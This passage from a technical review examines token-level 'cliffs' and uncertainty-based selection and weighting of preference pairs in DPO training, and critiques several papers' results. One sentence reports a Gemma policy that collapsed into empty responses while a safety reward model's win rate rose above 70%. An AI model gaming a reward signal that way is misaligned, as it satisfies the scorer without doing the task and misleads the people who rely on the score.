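| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 74.3% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 77.6% | 58% |

By this estimate, about 40% of all the cliffs are false. The number is plausible given how many positions the study tested. If the success probability stays at 0.5, noise alone passes the test about once in 330 tokens. The estimate would also explain why new rollouts confirmed the cliffs better for the Llama models than for the Qwen and Gemma models.

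The study instead concludes from the table that larger models shift from random sampling errors to deterministic ones. It also finds that the largest and smallest Qwen models almost always favour the same token at deterministic cliffs, and suggests that the family shares a bias. But two related models would usually favour the same token wherever either gives one token nearly all the probability, including in the second half of a long word.

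In the Llama models, most real cliffs occur where sampling picked a token other than the most probable one. These sampled-off tokens make up about three-quarters of Llama 3.1 8B's cliffs after removing the estimated false alarms, but less than 5% of all its tokens. In Qwen3-8B, switching to the most probable token raised the success probability at 15 of 17 sampled-off cliffs.

### Training on cliffs

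The researchers also built single-token pairs from cliffs in responses to the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. At each cliff, they took the model's ten most probable tokens and ran 64 rollouts from each. Every candidate that was not also a cliff became a chosen token, and the original cliff token was the rejected one. They call training on these pairs Cliff-DPO. For comparison, ordinary DPO used one right and one wrong full response to each problem where the model had produced both.

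Each cell gives the accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, in that order.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 78.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 36.0 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 57.0 / 51.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 83.2 / 78.4 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 35.7 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 56.6 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 81.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 41.4 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 61.4 / 54.0 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 / 78.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 36.2 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 57.3 / 51.9 |
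| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 / 79.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 37.4 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 62.0 / 53.7 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 / 78.3 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 40.4 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 62.9 / 54.9 |

Uncertain cliffs gave better results than ordinary DPO in all nine comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss covered about 21,000 tokens, compared with almost two million for ordinary DPO. Since both methods started from the same problems and checked final answers, this is better evidence for single-token pairs than the Phi-4 results. The test wasn't perfectly controlled, though, because Cliff-DPO also used a learning rate five times as high for the two smaller models. The researchers report that matching the settings made ordinary DPO worse.

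The third method, cDPO, comes from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. It trains one helper model on right solutions and another on wrong ones, then uses the contrast between them to weight the tokens of each rejected response. It does this without running rollouts from every position. It beat every version of Cliff-DPO on GSM1K for both Llama models, but Cliff-DPO did better on MATH500.

It is less clear that the kind of cliff matters. There were far fewer deterministic pairs, and the differences shrank when the researchers gave each kind the same number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lead of uncertain cliffs over deterministic ones fell to between 0.2 and 0.9 points. For Llama 3.2 1B, deterministic cliffs gave the best results on GSM8K and GSM1K. With all the available pairs, they also raised both small models' GSM8K accuracy by 2.2 points. If deterministic cliffs are false alarms,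 part of the improvement from every kind may come from something else, such as a general change in how the model writes its solutions.

Training on uncertain cliffs lowered the average probability of uncertain cliff tokens on new problems by only 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points. *Cliff Tokens* measured accuracy on these three benchmarks with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a shift of a few points can change which token is picked only where the top two were already close. Near-ties may therefore account for much of the measured improvement, unless training changed probabilities at other positions much more.

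### Is uncertainty a good guide?

A cliff can occur only at an uncertain position, but few uncertain positions are cliffs. In Llama 3.1 8B's responses, a third of all tokens came from positions above the entropy threshold, yet the model averaged only about half a cliff per response. A 300-token response would have about 100 uncertain positions, so fewer than one in a hundred of them would be a cliff.

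Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for changes in the final answer, whether or not it was correct. They generated a response from GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to find sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

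The probability of the token in the original response barely predicted where these changes occurred. The correlation was slightly positive, so changes were a little more common at confident tokens. This is surprising, because a near-certain token can hardly change the distribution of answers, just as it can't cause a cliff. Noise is one possible explanation. Another is that the statistical model can place a change a few tokens away from its cause. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to name an actress, and the distribution of answers switched from Robin Tunney, the correct answer, to Mia Sara as the model wrote Sara's name. Once it had written "Mia", the next token was no longer in doubt, so a change placed there would appear at a confident token. The correlation covers only the token's own probability, so it does not test the gap between the top two tokens.

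Some of the changes came at tokens that look trivial. In a problem about the cost of electricity, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket, but $504 if it was "by". Skipping formatting tokens, as TreeAdv does, is probably sensible on average, but it can miss cases like this one, where a bracket leads to a different calculation.

The method in *More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also excludes brackets and similar symbols. It branches wherever the entropy exceeds 1.0, continuing once from each of the two most probable tokens and decoding greedily until the next such position. The resulting tree provides training data for a reward model that scores individual steps. The paper's diagram shows branches at "is" and "on", which seem unlikely to change a solution by themselves.

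With natural logarithms, an even tie between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which is below the threshold of 1.0. The method would therefore not branch at a position where "4" and "six" each had a probability of 50%. It favours positions with many possible continuations, but follows only two of them.

Entropy can still be useful for finding varied solutions. On a set of competition problems, Cao and colleagues reached 57.4% accuracy with about 3,000 generated tokens by branching this way, compared with 57.2% and about 4,300 tokens for ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7. They used their reward model to pick the best solution in both cases. A preference pair also needs one token to be better than the other.

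### What it costs to find out

The top-two gap costs almost nothing, since the model computes the probabilities whenever it generates text. It also works for tasks where no program can check the answer. Rollouts are expensive because each one has to finish the response. If a response has T tokens and every position gets N rollouts of about the remaining length, the total is roughly

$$\frac{NT^2}{2}$$

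tokens. For 500 tokens and 64 rollouts, that is eight million tokens to examine one response. The cliff study needed an average of 34 minutes of processor time per response on GSM1K and about seven and a half hours on AIME. At the GSM1K rate, scanning the GSM8K training problems would take about 4,200 hours per model, before testing any alternative tokens. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per response, and found that they could have used half as many continuations with similar results.

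Recursive search takes much less compute. If one token in a 500-token response causes the whole change, about ten estimates are enough to find it. *Cliff Tokens* suggests caution, because comparing only the ends of four-token blocks found just 41% of its cliffs. The paper attributes this to falls and rises that cancel within a block. But false alarms would have the same effect, since a fall caused by one noisy estimate disappears when the comparison uses other positions. The 41% may therefore understate how well block-by-block checks work.

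A developer could also use the probabilities to choose where to run rollouts. By the earlier estimate from Chu and colleagues' data, a 500-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B has about 20 near-ties. Running five rollouts from each of the two tokens at every near-tie would take 200 rollouts, or about 50,000 tokens if the average rollout covers half the response. That is less than a hundredth of the tokens needed for the full scan.

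Five rollouts per token are too few to detect a small difference in success probability, but if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the better token will succeed more often about 94% of the time. The positions most worth training on therefore take the fewest rollouts to recognise. The developer would need to confirm each large difference with new rollouts, because some of the 20 positions will look important by chance.

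A filter for near-ties would miss "negative" in the Phi-4 example, which had a probability of 0.31 against 0.66 for the top token. Requiring only that the second most likely token have a probability of at least 0.1 would include it, as well as the later choice between tokens with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. It would also include more positions that turn out not to matter.

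## Does selecting or weighting pairs by uncertainty improve training?

Testing individual tokens with rollouts takes a lot of compute, so several methods estimate the uncertainty of a whole pair instead. Some drop uncertain pairs or give them less weight, while others seek them out. Reported benchmark scores are higher than plain DPO's for most of these methods, but other changes often explain much of the gain. In the most direct test of active selection, random choice did at least as well in most comparisons.

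### What is uncertain?

"Uncertainty" can refer to the policy's text, the scorer's preference or the implicit margin. The policy is uncertain about its text when it spreads probability over several next tokens. The scorer is uncertain when scoring the pair again, or using a similar scorer, might reverse the preference. An implicit margin near zero means training has not yet moved the policy towards either response.

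These measures of uncertainty often disagree. If two answers to the pens question diverge where "4" and "six" are nearly tied, the policy is uncertain about the text, but a program that checks for £8 still gives a definite verdict. If they diverge at "4" and "four", a judge model may be uncertain too. The implicit margin can't distinguish these pairs before training, because it is zero for both.

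The margin is also a poor guide to quality later on. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model only on clear pairs, and its margins varied about as widely on tied pairs as on clear ones. If the margins are normally distributed, selecting pairs with a margin above 10 or below −10 would keep 50% of the clear pairs and 45% of the tied ones.

Some methods select or weight pairs by the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. This gap can be computed before training, but it depends on the responses' length and wording as well as their quality.

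### Why the rules conflict

Uncertain pairs may be worth dropping because their labels are less reliable. When two responses have close scores, the scorer's errors are more likely to determine which one is labeled as preferred. Xiao and colleagues also got their worst results from pairs with nearly equal rewards.

The case for seeking uncertain pairs comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labeled. If the policy's implied rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, the label provides one bit of information. When the implied rewards differ by 2, one response has an 88% chance of winning, and the label provides only 0.53 bits on average. If these probabilities are accurate, the average weight in the DPO gradient also falls, from 0.50 to 0.21. But if two responses are equally good, the label may provide one bit, as a coin toss does, without teaching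 the policy anything about quality.

The best way to select pairs therefore depends largely on whether developers do it before or after labelling. Before labelling, the best candidates are pairs where the policy is unsure and the scorer is reliable, such as "4" and "six" when a program checks the answer. After a weak scorer has labelled everything, it makes more sense to remove the labels that are probably wrong.

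Yang, Cui and colleagues tested ways to choose which pairs to label for iterative DPO in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024). They found that labelling pairs with small implicit margins generally worked better than labelling random pairs or pairs with large margins.

### Dropping pairs that a second model doubts

*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes UPO, a method that repeatedly trains a policy on its own responses and selects pairs after labelling. The policy writes at least four responses to each new prompt, and a reward model ranks them. UPO keeps only pairs with a high-ranked chosen response and a low-ranked rejected one. Another model, the estimator, then predicts from the prompt and both responses whether the label is right.

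The estimator uses Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network and repeats the prediction, here ten times. If p_t is the estimator's probability on pass t that the label is right, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, the uncertainty of pair j is

$$B_j = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

and the method samples the pair for training with a probability proportional to (1 − B_j)^μ, where μ is a positive setting. This formula also comes from active learning. There, a high B marks an example worth labelling, because different versions of the model disagree about it. UPO favours pairs with a low B, because it already has the labels and wants to avoid the doubtful ones.

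However, B measures disagreement between the passes, not whether the label is likely to be right:

| Predictions that the label is right | B | Sampling weight with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on all ten passes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 on all ten passes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 on all ten passes | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 on five passes, 0.10 on five | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The formula treats a pair as fully reliable even if the estimator consistently predicts a tie or consistently predicts that the label is wrong. In practice, dropout probably changes predictions near 0.5 more than those near 0 or 1, so tied pairs would usually get a somewhat lower weight, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

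UPO also uses a form of label smoothing, with weight α on the reversed order. The printed formula is α = 1/(P_j + 1), where P_j is the pair's sampling probability. Since P_j is at most 1, α is never below 0.5, and with thousands of pairs it is close to 1. This would train the policy almost entirely on reversed labels. The paper's text describes the opposite behaviour, so the experiments presumably used a different scaling.

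The experiments started from Zephyr 7B after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.8% |
| DPO on existing labelled pairs | 9.1% |
| UPO without the estimator | 10.8% |
| UPO without the mixed loss | 12.7% |
| Full UPO | 13.0% |

The estimator accounts for 2.2 of the 3.9 points that UPO gained over DPO. The version without the estimator trained on all the generated pairs, so the comparison also changes the amount of data. A random selection of the same size would have been a better control. The benefit was small in mathematics, where a variant for individual reasoning steps raised Qwen2 7B's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.9% on GSM8K and from 55.8% to 56.3% on MATH.

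UPO's evaluation also measured label noise, which most work on these rules does not. Wang and colleagues took 200 pairs from each of three sources and compared four ways of selecting reliable ones. They report that their rule reduced noise by more than 20% relative to random selection, more than 10% relative to pairing the best response with a random worse one, and more than 3% relative to taking the largest reward margin. With 200 pairs, a noise rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the advantage over the largest margin may be due to chance. Since taking the largest margin requires only the reward model, most of the improvement over random selection seems possible without estimating uncertainty.

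The test pairs may also have been easier than typical on-policy pairs. For one source of pairs, Wang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's answer was better than the fine-tuned model's. Two samples from the same policy would often be much closer in quality.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) weakens the update when the reward models in an ensemble disagree. It improved on plain DPO, but the test used GPT-2 Medium, a very small model. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, January 2025) proposes selecting pairs by how much the reference model's probabilities for the two responses differ. It reports small gains on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with less than half of the training data.

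### Choosing close pairs, then giving them less weight

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, combine the two rules. For mathematics, reasoning and factual questions, they sample four responses to each prompt, and a judge model ranks them. They use the top response as the chosen one and a "hard negative" as the rejected one, selected so that its log-probability under the reference model is as close as possible to the chosen response's. They say this gives a stronger training signal near the decision boundary.

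This rule can favour the wrong pairs at a near-tie. Suppose the top response to the pens question contains "4" and reaches £8. Another response differs only in having "four", so the gap in log-probability is about 0.05. A third goes wrong at "six", and its log-probability differs from the top response's by 2. The rule picks the response with "four" as the rejected one, unless an earlier check excludes correct answers. The description doesn't make clear whether there is such a check.

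Abas and colleagues provide some evidence that labels on close pairs are less reliable. Human agreement was 72% at the 25th percentile of the reference-model gap, 78% at the median, 84% at the 75th percentile and 90% at the 90th. But the judge's confidence also rose over the same percentiles, from 0.61 to 0.88, so the gap itself may not explain the trend. They also don't specify whether "human agreement" means agreement among people or between people and the judge.

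To limit the damage from doubtful pairs, the method multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. It breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them. Uncertainty is high if repeated attempts produce different graphs or if a verifier is unsure whether the claims are true. With ū as the average uncertainty of the two responses and the default settings, the weight is

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0.05,\ \frac{1.2}{1+\bar u}\right)\right)$$

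A pair keeps its full weight up to an uncertainty of 0.2 and has half of it at 1.4.

The weight measures how uncertain each response is, not how hard it is to tell which is better. Two clear, correct answers, one containing "4" and the other "four", would both have low uncertainty, so the pair would get full weight even though its label is arbitrary. A pair with one correct answer and one confused answer could get less weight, although the better answer is obvious.

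The method also adds a score to the implicit margin, based on how well supported and well structured each response's reasoning is. The component tests show how much each part contributes to accuracy:

| Training | GSM8K | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7% | 41.8% |
| Uncertainty weights only | 58.9% | 42.1% |
| Reasoning score only | 60.3% | 43.4% |
| Both | 62.8% | 45.1% |

The weights alone added 0.2 points on GSM8K, about three of its 1,319 problems. They added 2.5 points when combined with the reasoning score, but Abas and colleagues don't explain why the combination matters so much. The component tests don't include a version with randomly chosen rejected responses, so they don't measure the benefit of choosing close pairs. The models are also hard to identify because the paper describes them only as two open families with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

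Another test reversed a random 20% of the labels. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.7% to 47.6% with DPO and from 62.8% to 55.9% with the full method. The weights cannot have singled out the reversed labels, because swapping chosen and rejected leaves ū unchanged. The reasoning score does change sign, but the printed loss would then give reversed labels more influence than correct ones. If the better response's score is higher by 1, a correct label gets a gradient weight of 0.27 at the start of training and a reversed one gets 0.73. The reported robustness must therefore have some other cause, or the code must differ from the formula.

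### Using the top-two gap inside the loss

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, directly use the gap between the top two token probabilities. Their method, IUPO, keeps the uncertain pairs and changes the probabilities that enter the DPO loss.

The scorer is reliable by the standards of this field. For code and database queries, a program runs the response, and for mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one. The rejected response is always a wrong answer from the policy. The pair is fully on-policy only when the chosen response is the policy's own correct answer. Otherwise, the chosen response is either a correct answer from the original model before fine-tuning or the reference solution.

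For each token, the method calculates the top-two gap, Δ_t, and adds a tiny constant to avoid zero. If the gap is below 0.3, the method also replaces the values for the next five tokens:

$$\Delta_{t+k} = \left(1-\frac{k}{5}\right)\Delta_t, \qquad k=1,\dots,5$$

It then multiplies the policy's probability for every token by the corresponding Δ. The reference model's probabilities stay the same. (The printed formula gives the fifth token a value of zero, which would make the logarithm infinite, so the software must handle that case differently.)

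If a gap of 0.02 occurs only in the chosen response, the factors for that token and the next four are 0.02, 0.016, 0.012, 0.008 and 0.004. With β = 0.1, they lower the margin by about 2.3, which raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.91 at the start of training. If the same gap occurs only in the rejected response, the weight falls to 0.09.

Li and colleagues describe this as fine-grained control over tokens. But if training treats each Δ as a fixed number, the adjustment only changes the size of the update for the whole pair. It would act on individual tokens only if the gradient also passed through Δ, and the paper doesn't specify whether it does.

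The near-tie where the two responses split usually has no effect. Both responses have the same text up to that point, so they have the same top-two gap there. The factors for the next five tokens depend only on that gap, so they are also the same and cancel in the margin, unless another small gap follows within the window. Uncertain tokens elsewhere in the responses therefore account for most of the method's effect.

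Llama 3 8B averaged 53.9% over six tests after DPO and 57.4% after three rounds of IUPO. Part of this 3.5-point gain comes from generating new pairs each round. After one round, the average was 56.1%, 2.2 points above DPO. More than two-thirds of that gain came from the programming test HumanEval, where the score rose from 38.4% to 47.6%. Llama had scored 59.2% on HumanEval before fine-tuning, so IUPO recovered only part of an earlier loss. On the two mathematics tests, one round of IUPO beat DPO by 0.6 and 0.4 points.

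Li and colleagues also found larger average gaps in correct answers than in incorrect ones. This suggests that a small gap may indicate an error in the policy's answer, but the study did not measure errors in the labels.

### Active selection against random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether active selection is worth the effort in online DPO. A judge labelled the selected pairs. Each run had 625 steps with batches of 64, and the random and active versions had the same labelling budget.

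The random version chose pairs uniformly. The active one followed a rule based on work by Muldrew and colleagues from 2024. It sampled M responses to each prompt and estimated the policy's entropy as

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

It kept the prompts with the highest entropy, where the text is most uncertain. From these it selected the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, in either direction, which are the pairs on which the policy has the strongest implicit preference. Yang and colleagues favoured the opposite rule for pairs, selecting those with a small margin.

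Both parts of the rule have weaknesses. The entropy formula doesn't divide by length, so it can favour prompts with long answers. A 300-token answer that averages 0.1 per token scores 30, whereas a much less predictable 20-token answer that averages 1 per token scores 20. At the first step, the implicit margins are all zero, so they can't rank the pairs.

Oh and colleagues used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. They measured how often the trained policy beat its starting version. The table shows all comparisons with GPT-5 judges, each averaged over three runs.

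| Judge | Policy and prompts | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 68.5% | 65.1% |

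Random choice beat active selection in all six comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, active selection left the policy no better than it was before online DPO. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the study's 27 combinations of judge, policy and prompts. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. The extra time could still be worthwhile if people provided the labels and active selection reduced the number needed, but these results show no such reduction.

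But win rates alone can mislead. One Gemma run ended up producing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%, as judged by Beaver, a reward model for safety. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In the harmlessness test with Beaver, Gemma's average accuracy fell 9.6 points with random selection and rose 0.1 points with active selection.

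The result for random selection has a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs, about what one collapse of 28 points and two unaffected runs would produce. In another setting, where the weakest reward model judged Llama's answers to general instructions, accuracy instead fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random selection. Active selection may make collapse less likely, but the study has too few runs to establish this.

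Selecting pairs with large margins could explain both the lower win rates with GPT-5 judges and any protection from collapse. If most labels agree with those margins, active selection mainly makes the updates smaller. Running random selection with a lower learning rate would test this explanation.

The study tests one active selection rule, which doesn't select for small margins, so it doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' result. It also doesn't measure label accuracy.

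*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) also favours large implicit margins, but it selects among pairs that already have labels. It keeps the pairs where the policy most strongly agrees with the label, to avoid learning accidental features of the data. This filters out ties better than a rule that ignores the label. By the same calculation from Chen and colleagues' figures, requiring a margin of at least 10 in favour of the chosen response would keep 44% of clear pairs and 24% of tied ones. But if the policy has a mistaken preference, this method would keep pairs whose labels are wrong in the same way.

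### Training differently on close pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) that close pairs are useful with a different loss. They first split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results were best for the group with the largest differences and worst for the group with the smallest.

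MixDPO sorts the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It uses DPO for pairs with a difference of at least 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

This makes sense when the label is arbitrary, because either of two good responses can serve as an example. Fine-tuning also doesn't amplify a slight preference in the labels. If "4" is in the chosen response in 60% of otherwise equal pairs and "four" in 40%, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the policy uses "4" 60% of the time. On the same pairs, DPO with the β of 0.01 that Pang and colleagues used would take a policy that starts at an even split to using "4" more than 99.9% of the time.

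On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, and Mistral 7B's from 5.1% to 7.7%. On Arena-Hard, though, Llama's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, while Mistral's barely changed. The gain on AlpacaEval also depended heavily on how many pairs Pang and colleagues moved from DPO to fine-tuning:

| Llama 3 8B, pairs used for fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
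|---|---|---|
| None, plain DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Rating difference below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Rating difference below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Rating difference below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Only the smallest threshold beat plain DPO after correction for length. At the largest threshold, about half of the pairs were used for fine-tuning, and almost all the benefit of preference training disappeared.

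In a further test, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that the closest pairs went to DPO and the others to fine-tuning. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO. They argue that this shows robustness to errors in the ratings, because the result is still comparable to the baselines. But misplacing a tenth of the data also removed the whole gain. Finding close pairs by a reward model's scores gave 7.1%, and finding them by the distance between the responses' embeddings gave 8.8%, both also below plain DPO.

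The study measured benchmark scores, not label accuracy, so it cannot show whether the closest pairs had worse labels or were harmful for another reason, such as likelihood displacement. A small test with exact ties gave mixed results. Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Llama's win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% with high-quality pairs and 2.9% with low-quality pairs, while Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%. The ratings may have missed real differences between the responses, or the rise may be noise. Mistral's gains were up to two-thirds of its improvement from plain DPO on the full dataset.
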